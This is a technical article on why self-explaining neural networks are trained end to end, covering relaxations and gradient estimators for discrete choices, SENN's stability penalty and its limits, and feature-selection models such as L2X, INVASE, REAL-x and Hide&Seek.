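# End-to-end differentiability in self-explaining neural networks and its cost to the explanations they can give

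## What end-to-end differentiability means and why self-explaining models are asked to have it

A self-explaining neural network produces a prediction and an explanation of it in the same computation. A film review classifier, for example, might output "positive" along with the four words of the review that it used. In other networks, the explanation may be a weight for each input feature, a logical rule, a path through a decision tree, a comparison with a stored example, or an English sentence.

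The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. LIME, a well-known post-hoc method, explains a single prediction by fitting a linear regression to the model's behaviour on similar inputs, as Camburu describes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The regression is easy to read, but it is a separate model and may work quite differently from the one it explains. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the prediction. Much of the interest in self-explaining networks comes from doubts about the faithfulness of post-hoc methods.

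Designers usually also want such a network to be end-to-end differentiable, meaning that training can propagate the derivative of the loss back through every step to every parameter. But many natural explanations involve discrete choices, such as whether a word is selected or a rule applies. These choices have no useful derivative, so designers have to change the training method, the explanation, or both.

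### Loss, gradient and chain rule

The loss L is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Gradient descent computes the derivative of L with respect to each parameter w (each adjustable number in the network) and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The new value of w is w − η · dL/dw, where η is the step size. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives.

A network is a chain of steps, and by the chain rule its derivative is the product of the steps' derivatives. If a parameter w sets a mask value m, m changes the masked input z, and z changes the loss L, then dL/dw = dL/dz · dz/dm · dm/dw. Backpropagation computes these products for all parameters in one backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) points out that nudging each of N parameters separately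 and measuring the effect would take N times as much computation. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, and training can't improve any parameter whose only route to the loss runs through that step.

End-to-end differentiability does not require a network to be smooth everywhere. Very successful networks use the rectifier, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that differentiating along a path of computation requires the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. For the network to learn, the slope must also be nonzero often enough.

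### The requirement and the reasons for it

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these networks by two properties, end-to-end differentiability and providing an explanation simultaneously with the prediction. This definition excludes ordinary decision trees, which work well on ready-made features but provide no gradient for training a neural network beneath them. It also excludes systems that call a program parser outside the network, even when the resulting program is an excellent explanation. For example, the parser might turn the question "how many red cubes are there?" into a program that finds the red things, keeps the cubes and counts them, which the system then runs.

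A self-explaining model does not have to be end-to-end differentiable. Camburu's definition requires only that the architecture include a module that generates explanations. Her examples include INVASE, a network that selects the important features of each input, which is trained by reinforcement learning and is not end-to-end differentiable. Decision trees are also not entirely excluded, since some can be trained with gradients. Soft decision trees replace each yes-or-no split with a weighting, and GradTree trains a tree using an approximate gradient.

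The main reason for the requirement is a shortage of labels. A hospital archive contains diagnoses but seldom has marks on every pixel that justified them. Some of the networks that Camburu reviews learn from human explanations, but others have labels only for the final prediction. In these networks, a selector chooses part of the input and a predictor makes its prediction from that part. The selector can learn only from the predictor's loss, so the derivative of that loss has to reach the selector.

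End-to-end differentiability lets the prediction loss train the selector, but that loss may not be enough to determine the right explanation, so the selector can still learn a wrong one. In an experiment in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026), networks had to classify photographs as cats or birds, but the only label was the number of cats in each bag of four. All 32 networks trained end to end with the standard optimiser Adam got all 256 training counts right, as did 28 of 32 trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. They still mislabelled individual photographs, because a count of one is right whichever of the four photographs the network labels as the cat.

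Designers also want joint training because it can adapt the predictor to the evidence it will get, and the selector to what the predictor can use. The effect on accuracy varies. Camburu cites a sentiment classifier that lost no accuracy when its designers added an explanation module, and a model for commonsense questions that improved, though that model also learned from human explanations, which may account for the gain. She notes that where joint training greatly reduces accuracy, one may prefer an ordinary network with a post-hoc method. Joint training also makes leakage possible, in which information passes to the predictor through the explanation in a form that the explanation's reader does not see.

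Another reason to ask for end-to-end differentiability is speed. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) timed four selector–predictor models on the same synthetic data. The times cover training on 10,000 examples and explaining 10,000 more. The two end-to-end differentiable models, L2X and their own Hide&Seek, took 3 and 5 seconds. REAL-x, which trains its predictor separately, took 1 minute 16 seconds, and INVASE took 1 hour 19 minutes. Differentiability doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models differ in size. INVASE has about 30 times as many parameters as Hide&Seek. L2X and REAL-x each have about 17 times as many, so they make a fairer comparison, and REAL-x still took about 25 times as long as L2X. L2X was the fastest of the four, but it found far fewer of the truly relevant features than the other three.

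### Why a discrete choice stops the gradient

For example, a gate might decide whether the predictor sees a certain word. The gate opens if a parameter w is above 0. The loss is 0.3 with the gate open and 0.9 with it closed. At the start w = −1, so the gate is closed.

If w moves to −0.99 or −1.01, the gate stays closed and the loss stays at 0.9, so the derivative is 0. Gradient descent will therefore leave w at −1, although opening the gate would cut the loss by two thirds. The hard gate has a derivative everywhere except at w = 0, but that derivative is always zero. The if statement in ordinary programming has the same defect. As *AlgoNet* (2019) explains, a gradient passes through whichever branch the program took, but the condition that chose the branch gets a derivative of zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) therefore treats differentiation through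 the branches and through the condition as separate problems.

Chance removes the flatness. Let the gate open with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.269 at w = −1. The expected loss is then 0.269 × 0.3 + 0.731 × 0.9 = 0.739, and it changes smoothly with w. Its derivative is

σ(w) · (1 − σ(w)) · (0.3 − 0.9) = 0.197 × (−0.6) = −0.118.

The sign is negative, so gradient descent raises w and the gate opens more often.

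This calculation used the loss for both settings of the gate. With d gates there are 2^d settings, and an exact gradient needs the loss for all of them, as Sornwanee notes in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026). A twenty-word review with one gate per word has more than a million settings. The expected loss has a gradient, but we can't get it by drawing one setting at random and differentiating through it, because the draw is itself a hard choice and the gradient through it is, in Sornwanee's words, "either zero or undefined".

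### Four ways round the problem

A relaxation replaces the discrete choice with a continuous quantity that has a gradient. A hard mask keeps or removes each part of the input, while a soft mask gives each part a weight between 0 and 1. The soft version of the gate would let through 0.269 of the word's signal. The whole model is then differentiable, but the predictor has learned partly from a word that the explanation may show as removed.

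The most common refinement is Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) and another group discovered independently. It starts from an exact recipe for random choice. To draw one of k options with probabilities π₁ to π_k, add a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution to each log π_i and take the option with the highest total. Taking the highest is the discrete step, so Gumbel-softmax puts a softmax in its place:

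y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

The weights y_i add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how close they come to putting all the weight on one option. Suppose the random numbers for the gate are 0.9 for open and 0.2 for closed. Closed has the higher total, so the exact method shuts the gate. The relaxed gate is 43% open at τ = 1 and 5% open at τ = 0.1. Lower temperatures bring the weights closer to the real choice but make the gradients erratic, so Jang and colleagues started high and lowered the temperature during training. They relaxed the choices only in training and made them hard at evaluation. The discretisation gap is the difference in behaviour between the soft model that training produced and the hard version that the reader sees.

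**Estimating the gradient.** The second approach keeps the hard choice and uses a gradient estimator, a rule that supplies an approximate or random gradient for it. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, multiplies the loss of one random run by the derivative of the log-probability of the choice made in that run. Bengio and colleagues show that for a gate this product is (h − σ(w)) × L, where h is 1 if the gate opened and 0 if it did not. An open gate gives 0.731 × 0.3 = +0.219 and a closed one gives −0.269 × 0.9 = −0.242. Weighted by how often each happens, they average −0.118, which is the exact gradient. The estimator is unbiased and does not require differentiating through the gate.

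Single samples can mislead badly, though. The +0.219 pushes w down even though the gate opened and the loss was low. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average loss, from the loss, so that the update depends on whether a run went better or worse than usual. Even so, the variance grows with the number of choices, and each gate's update depends on a loss that all the other gates also affected.

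The straight-through estimator, from the same 2013 paper, uses the hard choice on the way forward and pretends on the way back that the choice was soft. In its simplest form it treats the derivative of the choice as 1. A common variant uses the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.197 for the gate. It needs a single run and has low variance, but it depends on how the loss behaves between "closed" and "open", where the hard model never goes. The losses 0.9 − 0.6h and 0.9 − 0.6h² agree at both ends, and yet the estimator treats them differently:

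| Estimator, at w = −1 | Gate opens | Gate stays closed | Average (exact: −0.118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | +0.219 | −0.242 | −0.118 |
| Score function, baseline 0.739 | −0.321 | −0.043 | −0.118 |
| Straight-through, loss 0.9 − 0.6h | −0.118 | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Straight-through, loss 0.9 − 0.6h² | −0.236 | 0 | −0.063 |

The error in the last row reflects a general limit. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, prove that for common discrete variables, no estimator that differentiates the loss at the sampled value can be exact for every differentiable loss. Straight-through is exact for linear functions. ReinMax, a later relative, is exact for quadratic ones and would get the last row right on average, but it is noisier. In one test by Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, its gradients had a standard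 deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for straight-through. An estimator can also avoid bias by running the rest of the network several times with different settings (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*), but this takes more computation.

Many systems make a hard choice in the forward pass and use Gumbel-softmax in the backward pass. Accounts such as *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describe this hybrid as having low bias at low temperature. But a lemma in *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, part of the bias remains however low the temperature, because the two passes use different values.

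A related technique, numerical differentiation, works on modules whose inner workings the programmer can't access. It changes the module's inputs slightly and measures how the outputs change. *BOND* (Clark, Rasouli and colleagues, 2025) does this only for the closed module and uses backpropagation for the rest of the network, so the number of runs depends on the module's inputs, not the network's parameters. On a small housing dataset, it needed 10 forward passes per training step, whereas perturbing every parameter would have taken 23,000. With a 500-input module inside an image classifier, it reached 93.4% accuracy, the same as ordinary backpropagation, and each step took about a third longer. But the method assumes that the module is smooth. With the hard gate, changing w from −1 to −0.99 still leaves the loss unchanged, so numerical differentiation doesn't help with discrete choices.

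**Alternating with a discrete search.** Gradient steps can also alternate with a discrete search, which needs no gradient. In abductive learning, a reasoning program searches for concept labels that would produce the known answer, the network takes some gradient steps towards those labels, and the search starts again from the network's new predictions. For the gate, the search would try both settings, find that "open" gives a lower loss, and pass it on as a label. The loss for that label, −log σ(w), has a gradient of −0.731 at w = −1, which pushes the gate strongly towards "open". The explanation can remain as discrete as its designer likes. The method is limited by the size of the search, since trying every setting of d gates again takes 2^d trials.

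REAL-x trains its predictor and selector separately. The predictor is trained first, on inputs with randomly deleted features, and the selector then learns which features the finished predictor needs. The selector's choice is still discrete, so REAL-x uses a gradient estimator for it, but no derivative has to adjust both parts at once. The predictor also cannot adapt to the selector's choices, which prevents the leakage that Ellinson and colleagues found in INVASE and L2X. However, the predictor must work with any subset of features that the selector might pick, and the number of subsets doubles with every feature.

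### When a gradient exists and still does not help

A model can be differentiable at every step and still learn nothing. With w = −10 in place of −1, the random gate has a gradient of about −0.00003, which is too small to move it in any reasonable time. Making the soft gate resemble the hard one more closely also weakens the gradient. If σ(10w) replaces σ(w), the gate at w = −1 is nearly shut, as it should be, but the gradient is over 400 times smaller than before.

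Rule learners run into this in practice. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) compares estimators inside FLARE, a network that learns fuzzy rules. A clipped version of straight-through gives no gradient to candidates far behind the current choice, so a condition that starts far behind cannot recover. This version lost between 1.65 and 4.17 points of F1, a measure of classification quality. Other learners in the same comparison use grafting, which runs a discrete and a soft model side by side, takes the loss from the discrete one and sends the gradient through the soft one.

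The opposite danger is that the gradient works well, but for a different model from the one that will be used. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) measured this effect in a system that turns human movement into discrete codes for a language model. With the straight-through estimator, training used the same hard codes as the finished system, and the final validation error was 0.36. Without it, and with nothing else changed, the error was 0.99 and 323 of the 512 codes went unused. These codes are not explanations, but a network that trains on soft masks and displays hard ones takes the same risk.

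After training with a substitute for an operation, it is sensible to test with the original. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *XAI-REFINE*, where they correct a brain-age model by changing its explanations. When the operation that measures an explanation is not differentiable, they train with a differentiable substitute, then apply the original to check whether the intended change happened.

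### What a model can explain and what it can compute

The expressiveness of explanations is the range of explanations a model can produce, which can differ greatly from the range of functions it can compute. Ji and colleagues describe two forms that show this difference. One is a linear form with changing coefficients, f(x) = α₁(x)x₁ + … + α_N(x)x_N + φ, popularized by the self-explaining network of 2018. If a network can choose the coefficients freely, this form can reproduce any function F wherever x₁ is not zero, by setting α₁(x) to F(x)/x₁ and the other coefficients and φ to 0. The predictor is then as powerful as any black box, but its explanation is still only N numbers.

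The other form, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_N(x_N) + φ, explains a prediction with one curve per feature, but it also restricts what the predictor can compute. For example, it cannot compute x₁ · x₂. Adding terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features fixes this, but the number of terms grows exponentially and the explanation soon becomes too long to read. An accuracy test would reveal the weakness of the additive form but not the weakness of the linear form, so accuracy is a poor guide to what a model's explanations have lost.

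L2X uses Gumbel-softmax in a way that requires the designer to fix the number of selected features in advance, the same for every input. This limits the explanations it can give. The synthetic data of Ellinson and colleagues has eleven features, which allows 2,048 possible selections if the number is free to vary, but only 330 if L2X fixes it at four. The restriction comes from this particular relaxation, not from differentiability in general. Hide&Seek is also end-to-end differentiable, but it lets the number vary from input to input by using a soft mask, with a threshold of 0.5 to decide which features are selected.

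Even with a perfect gradient, other problems would remain. Ji and colleagues call selecting a feature subset both "computationally intractable and not differentiable", and these are separate obstacles. A relaxation or an estimator addresses the lack of a gradient but does not reduce the number of possible subsets, and gradient descent may still settle on a poor one.

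## Coefficients that change with the input: the self-explaining network of 2018

A linear form whose coefficients change with the input can reproduce almost any function, so the form alone does not make the coefficients meaningful. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives them meaning through training. Its model, usually called SENN, explains a prediction with a list of numbers, which already have gradients, so it needs neither a relaxation nor a gradient estimator. The model's drawbacks come from the penalty that keeps the coefficients stable and from the features that the coefficients multiply.

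### The model and its five conditions

The starting point is linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. People can read it because each xᵢ is something measured, each θᵢ gives the strength and direction of that feature's effect, and the effects simply add up. SENN generalises this in three ways. A neural network θ computes new coefficients for every input. A function h turns the input into k concepts, such as pen strokes in place of pixels. An aggregator g then combines the products:

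f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)).

The explanation is the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). In a digit classifier, for example, the concept "diagonal stroke" might have the value 0.8 and the coefficient 5 for the class "7". If g is a sum, the concept would add 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the score for "7".

The definition has five conditions:

1. g is monotone and additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each product.
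2. Raising a product θᵢhᵢ never lowers the output, so ∂g/∂zᵢ ≥ 0, where zᵢ stands for the product.
3. θ is "locally difference bounded" by h. Around every x₀ there is a neighbourhood and a constant L such that ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of the input.
5. k is small.

The choice of g, a plain sum in all the 2018 experiments, settles conditions 1 and 2. Conditions 4 and 5 depend on the application. Only condition 3 needs special training. It prevents the coefficients from changing much unless the concepts change too. A medical model with one set of weights below age 65 and another above it would break this condition, because no finite L allows the jump at 65. Gradient descent could train both sets of weights if the designer fixed the threshold in advance, so the model is excluded to keep explanations stable, not to keep the network differentiable.

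Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, relate SENN to varying-coefficient models, an older statistical family in which coefficients change smoothly with other variables. They also compare it with contextual explanation networks, which compute the coefficients from separate context variables. SENN computes both the coefficients and the features they multiply from the same input, which causes a difficulty that a separate context avoids.

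### Two uses of the derivative

The training loss has three parts:

L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂).

L_y measures the prediction error, and L_θ measures how unstable the coefficients are. L_h applies when the network learns its own concepts, and measures how much the input differs from x̂, the version a decoder rebuilds from those concepts. λ and ξ set the weights of L_θ and L_h.

Gradient descent on this loss is the first use of differentiability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that back-propagation can train the model end to end if g is continuous, but continuity does not guarantee a useful gradient. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side is continuous and never decreases, yet no gradient passes through its flat parts. The Cantor function also climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point. Marcinkevičs and Vogt restate condition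 2 with a slope strictly above zero, which excludes both examples. Even then, a hard step inside θ or h would block the gradient to the parameters behind it. The implemented SENN avoided these problems because its g was a sum, which has a slope of 1 everywhere, and its θ and h were ordinary networks.

The stability penalty uses derivatives again, this time with respect to the input. If the coefficients were constants, the chain rule would give f the gradient θᵀJ_h, where the Jacobian J_h is the table of derivatives of every concept with respect to every input feature. The penalty is the distance between this and the real gradient:

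L_θ(f) = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖.

When g is a sum, the product rule gives the gradient of Σθᵢhᵢ as Σθᵢ∇hᵢ + Σhᵢ∇θᵢ. The first of these sums is θᵀJ_h, so subtracting it leaves a penalty of ‖Σhᵢ∇θᵢ‖, the norm of the part of the gradient that comes from the coefficients changing.

To reduce this penalty, training has to differentiate it with respect to the parameters, which means taking a derivative of a derivative. This restricts the explanations to concepts that vary by degree. If concepts were strictly present or absent, J_h would be zero almost everywhere, and the penalty could no longer be used to compare a coefficient with the effect of its concept.

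### What a zero penalty costs

Suppose that the features are the raw inputs, h(x) = x, and that there is no offset. Then f(x) = θ(x)·x, and J_h is the identity matrix. A penalty of exactly zero everywhere means that θ(x) = ∇f(x), so

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.

Now multiply the input by a positive number t. By the chain rule, the derivative of f(tx) with respect to t is ∇f(tx)·x, which the equation above makes equal to f(tx)/t. It follows that

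d/dt [f(tx)/t] = [t · f(tx)/t − f(tx)]/t² = 0.

So f(tx)/t is constant, and setting t = 1 shows that the constant is f(x). Hence f(tx) = t f(x), which means that doubling every input doubles the output.

If f is also smooth at the origin, it has to be linear. For every t > 0, f(tx)/t equals f(x), and as t shrinks towards zero it approaches ∇f(0)·x, so f(x) = ∇f(0)·x, with the same coefficients for every input. Any nonlinear f must therefore have a kink at the origin. One example is the length of a vector, √(x₁² + x₂²). At (3, 4) its gradient is (0.6, 0.8), and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 gives the correct length, 5.

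The function x₁x₂ doesn't escape. At (2, 3) its value is 6 and its gradient is (3, 2). Used as coefficients, the gradient gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the right answer. Other coefficients do give 6, but they misstate how sensitive the function is to each input:

| Coefficients at (2, 3) | Sum | Distance from the gradient (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 12 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1) | 6 | 1.80 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 2.00 |
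| (2.08, 0.62) | 6 | 1.66 |

The coefficients (1.5, 1) split the prediction evenly, but each is half the true sensitivity. The last row is as close to the gradient as coefficients can get when their contributions must add up to 6. In linear regression, a single coefficient determines both a feature's share of the prediction and the effect of changing that feature slightly. For a product, these require different coefficients, and training cannot change that.

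In practice, training does not drive the penalty to zero. λ is often small (one of the published MNIST examples used 0.0002), and the penalty applies only at the training inputs. A trained SENN can therefore still compute something close to x₁x₂, with coefficients that are a compromise between shares and sensitivities. The reader can't tell from the explanation which of the two the coefficients are closer to.

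Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the offset out of their formulas. A constant offset changes little, but one that varies with the input removes the restriction completely. At (2, 3) the model could use the coefficients (3, 2) with an offset of −6, which gives the right answer and a penalty of zero, but the explanation would then include a −6 that belongs to no feature. Using a separate context also helps. If x₂ only sets the coefficient and x₁ is the only feature to explain, the coefficient is 3, which is correct in both senses.

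Even a correct slope describes only the immediate surroundings of an input. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) contrasts SENN's explanations, which are close to a tangent at one point, with explanations made by fitting a line to a whole neighbourhood. The two can differ considerably where the function curves.

### The ban on interactions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not allow g to multiply concepts together, so that a reader can see the effect of each concept separately. Differentiability does not require this restriction, because z₁z₂ is smooth, with the gradient (z₂, z₁), and a network could train through it without difficulty.

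The ban may also be unnecessary for readability. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe additive models by Caruana and colleagues that include terms for pairs of features. A reader can view each pair's term as a heat map, and in a study of pneumonia risk these models performed as well as unreadable ones.

The ban also applies only to g, so the features can interact freely inside θ. With θ₁(x) = x₂ and θ₂(x) = 0, SENN computes x₁x₂ exactly, and at (2, 3) the explanation is "x₁ has coefficient 3, x₂ has coefficient 0". The explanation doesn't show that the 3 came from x₂. The stability penalty discourages this solution but, as the table shows, it can't lead to one with a faithful explanation while the features are x₁ and x₂ alone.

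### Moving the difficulty into the concepts

Learned concepts loosen the restriction. If the encoder h learns x₁x₂ as a concept, a constant coefficient of 1 gives the right value and a penalty of zero. An encoder could even learn the whole prediction as a single concept, which would make the explanation stable and short but useless. The reconstruction loss discourages this, since one number is seldom enough to rebuild an image.

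The argument about doubling applies to the concepts as it did to the raw inputs. If the concepts can vary independently around zero and the prediction depends smoothly on them, a zero penalty makes the prediction a fixed linear combination of concepts, which is what the last layer of an ordinary neural network computes. The penalty has moved the complexity from θ into h, so the explanation is only as readable as the concepts.

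Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned concepts to preserve the relevant information, overlap little, and have an immediate meaning for people. To promote the first two properties, they train h as an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) and encourage it to activate few concepts. The loss has no term for the third property; instead, they show the reader the training examples in which each concept is strongest.

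*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared five concepts that SENN learned from handwritten digits with four human ones: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. One learned concept corresponded to vertical lines (with a correlation of 0.71), another to horizontal lines and a third to loops. The other two matched none of the four well. They may still mean something to a person, but nothing in SENN shows what.

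### The experiments of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), several small tables from the UCI repository, and COMPAS, a dataset of demographic features with risk scores for reoffending from a private company's algorithm. The network learned its concepts for the images, but for the tables they used the raw features as concepts and a small network to compute the coefficients.

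SENN's accuracy held up well. On MNIST, it reached 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On COMPAS, it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 78.56%, which the paper describes as normal for a network of that size. These datasets are easy by later standards, and the COMPAS data was filtered to remove examples whose labels differed from those of most identical examples.

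To test faithfulness, they removed one feature at a time, measured the fall in the predicted probability, and checked whether it correlated with the feature's coefficient. But they removed a feature from SENN by setting its coefficient to zero, after the network θ had already used that feature to compute all the other coefficients. The test therefore checks the final addition but not how the coefficients were computed. In the x₁x₂ example with coefficients (3, 0), it would show no change when x₂ is removed, although setting x₂ itself to zero would take the prediction from 6 to 0.

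The stability test is more convincing. For each input, it searches for a nearby input that changes the explanation as much as possible. SENN is differentiable, so this search could follow the gradient. The post-hoc methods are not end-to-end differentiable, so they were tested by trial and error, with 40 evaluations for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the others. A weaker search tends to miss the worst case, which makes the post-hoc methods look more stable than they are, but SENN was still far more stable on the UCI tables.

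The image results are harder to compare. For one picture of a 7, the poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reports an instability of 0.01 for SENN and 0.91 to 6.23 for six other methods. Each figure is the change in the explanation divided by the change in what the explanation refers to, which is pixels for the other methods but learned concepts for SENN. If small changes in the image cause disproportionately large changes in the concepts, the divisor grows and SENN looks more stable.

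### Reproductions and an attack

Four graduate students rebuilt SENN from scratch and reported the results in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. The accuracies listed with their code, 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, were close to the originals. But accuracy fell considerably more than in the 2018 paper as they strengthened the stability penalty, and they struggled to find any example whose explanation made sense. They caution that many factors could account for the difference.

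They also found faults in the method itself. A preference for few active concepts does not stop one concept from mixing, say, the thickness and roundness of a digit. The examples in which a concept is strongest are a rather arbitrary guide to its meaning, since the weakest ones might suggest another. The coefficient alone can mislead, because a positive coefficient on a negative concept value lowers the score. Their own version used a different autoencoder that encourages independent concepts and shows each one as a series of gradually changing images, but the concepts still overlapped.

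A second reimplementation, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, separates handwriting style from the information needed to recognise the digit. Its accuracy was similar to SENN's. With a little random noise added to the concepts, its decoder still produced recognisable digits more often than SENN's. The model was not clearly better at keeping the concepts distinct.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the explanations of a SENN with 12 concepts. They changed each pixel of an image of a 9 by at most 0.3, which moved its concept values towards those of a 2 but left the predicted digit the same and the coefficients almost unchanged. Over the whole test set, the attack typically brought an image's concept values closer to those of some image of another digit than the concept values of natural images of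 the same digit are to each other.

The attack exposes a gap in the definition, which limits how much the coefficients may change with the concepts (condition 3) but not how much the concepts may change with the image. The same gap affects the stability score on images. Zheng and colleagues suggest applying a similar limit to h, or training the encoder on attacked images. A later student project, *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tries to keep the concepts stable for similar images with the same label. These remedies are compatible with end-to-end training, so the encoder's lack of protection is not due to differentiability.

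### Fixed coefficients, or readable features

Several later models kept the basic design. *C-SENN* (2022) adds contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combines SENN's concepts with others learned from human labels. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the original three-part loss in a system that learns by trial and error.

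In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) replaced the changing coefficients with constant ones. In their image classifier, the relation between a feature and a class is positive, negative or neutral, and is the same for every image. Each class uses an average of five of the 50 features. Constant coefficients are perfectly stable, so the stability penalty is unnecessary.

Each final-layer weight is +α, −α or zero, where α is a single number for the whole layer. This choice is discrete, and gradient descent does not make it. Norrenbrock and colleagues first train an ordinary network and select 50 of its features. A separate solver then fits a sparse final layer. They keep only the largest weights, five per class on average, and replace each with +α or −α. They then fix that layer, adjust the rest of the network by gradient descent, and repeat the cycle. The final network uses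 the same rounded coefficients that the reader sees, so there is no discretisation gap.

Q-SENN loses little accuracy. It reached 74.3% on ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 classes of photographs, against 76.1% for an ordinary network with the same underlying architecture. On a standard set of bird photographs, it reached 85.9% against 86.7%. On a bird test where the backgrounds matched the species in training but not in testing, it reached 67.3% against 39.4%. A version without the rounding scored 85.4% and 70.0% on the two bird tests, so making the coefficients discrete did not reduce accuracy on the first and reduced it by 2.7 points on the second.

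Q-SENN loses the ability to give a feature different weights in different images. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the limit of five features for readability, based on how much a person can follow at once, but they did not test this with people. The features also still need names, so the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to pick a description for each one from a list of bird attributes. When they ranked the attributes by how well each actually fitted the feature, CLIP's choice came 43rd on average, compared with about 157th for a random choice. Among only the attributes of the same type as CLIP's choice, such as wing colours, it came between second and third on average, though that type was not always the right one for the feature.

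Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, by contrast, gave up the learned concepts. They object that SENN multiplies the outputs of two black boxes, whereas an ordinary network has only one. Their PiNets still use coefficients that change with the input, but apply them to features that people can already read, such as pixels or expert measurements. PiNets do not require a coefficient to match the slope of the prediction, so in the x₁x₂ example they would allow either (1.5, 1) or (3, 0).

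This allows the network to produce coefficients that add up correctly but mean nothing. In one experiment, PiNets classified images by whether they contained a triangle, and the coefficients were supposed to highlight the triangle's pixels. A version that computed the coefficients with a simple layer classified the images accurately but highlighted the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions that preserved the spatial layout of the image highlighted them well. Both kinds are end-to-end differentiable and were trained on the same labels, so the improvement came from the architecture. Providing the correct pixels for 25 images during training, 3% of the training set, further improved the explanations substantially without reducing accuracy.

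## Choosing which input features mattered for each prediction

SENN's explanation has a coefficient for every feature. A shorter explanation names only the features a particular prediction depended on, such as age and blood pressure for one patient and a single blood test for another. Including or excluding a feature is a discrete choice, and four selector–predictor systems, L2X, INVASE, REAL-x and Hide&Seek, make it trainable in different ways.

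The goal is to find the smallest set of features S for which p(y | x_S) = p(y | x), meaning that the selected features predict the label y as well as the whole input does. Training usually minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty λ for each selected feature. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) shows that L2X, INVASE and REAL-x all optimise versions of one objective. The three methods differ in how they draw the mask that selects features, how they limit its size and how they train the predictor.

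### Four ways to train the selector

**L2X.** Chen, Song and colleagues designed L2X (*Learning to Explain*, 2018) to explain an existing model, so they trained its predictor to imitate that model. If the predictor and selector are trained on the true labels instead, they form a self-explaining network. The selector scores every feature. L2X then uses the scores to make k random draws with Gumbel-softmax, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the features, usually mostly on one feature. A feature's mask value is its largest weight in any draw. With three features and k = 2, draws of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) give the mask (0.90, 0.10, 0.80). L2X multiplies the features by this mask, and every step has a gradient. After training, it stops making draws and selects the k features with the highest scores.

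Yoon, Jordon and Schaar kept the choice discrete in *INVASE*. The selector gives each feature a probability, and INVASE includes or excludes each one independently, so the number of features can vary from input to input. Training uses an actor-critic method from reinforcement learning. The selector's gradient comes from REINFORCE, applied to the predictor's loss, and the baseline is the loss of a third network that takes all the features as input.

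**REAL-x**, introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), draws the selector's mask as INVASE does but trains the predictor on separate masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input. The published algorithm updates both networks in the same loop, though training the predictor first performs similarly. REAL-x trains the selector with REBAR, a score-function estimator that uses a relaxed mask to reduce its noise.

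**Hide&Seek.** Ellinson and colleagues replace part of each feature with noise:

z = m x + (1 − m) x̂.

Here m is the feature's mask value, between 0 and 1, and x̂ is that feature's value in a randomly chosen training example. If the temperature is 30°C, x̂ is 10°C and m is 0.8, the predictor receives 26°C. The formula is smooth in m, so a single loss can train both networks without a gradient estimator. After training, a feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

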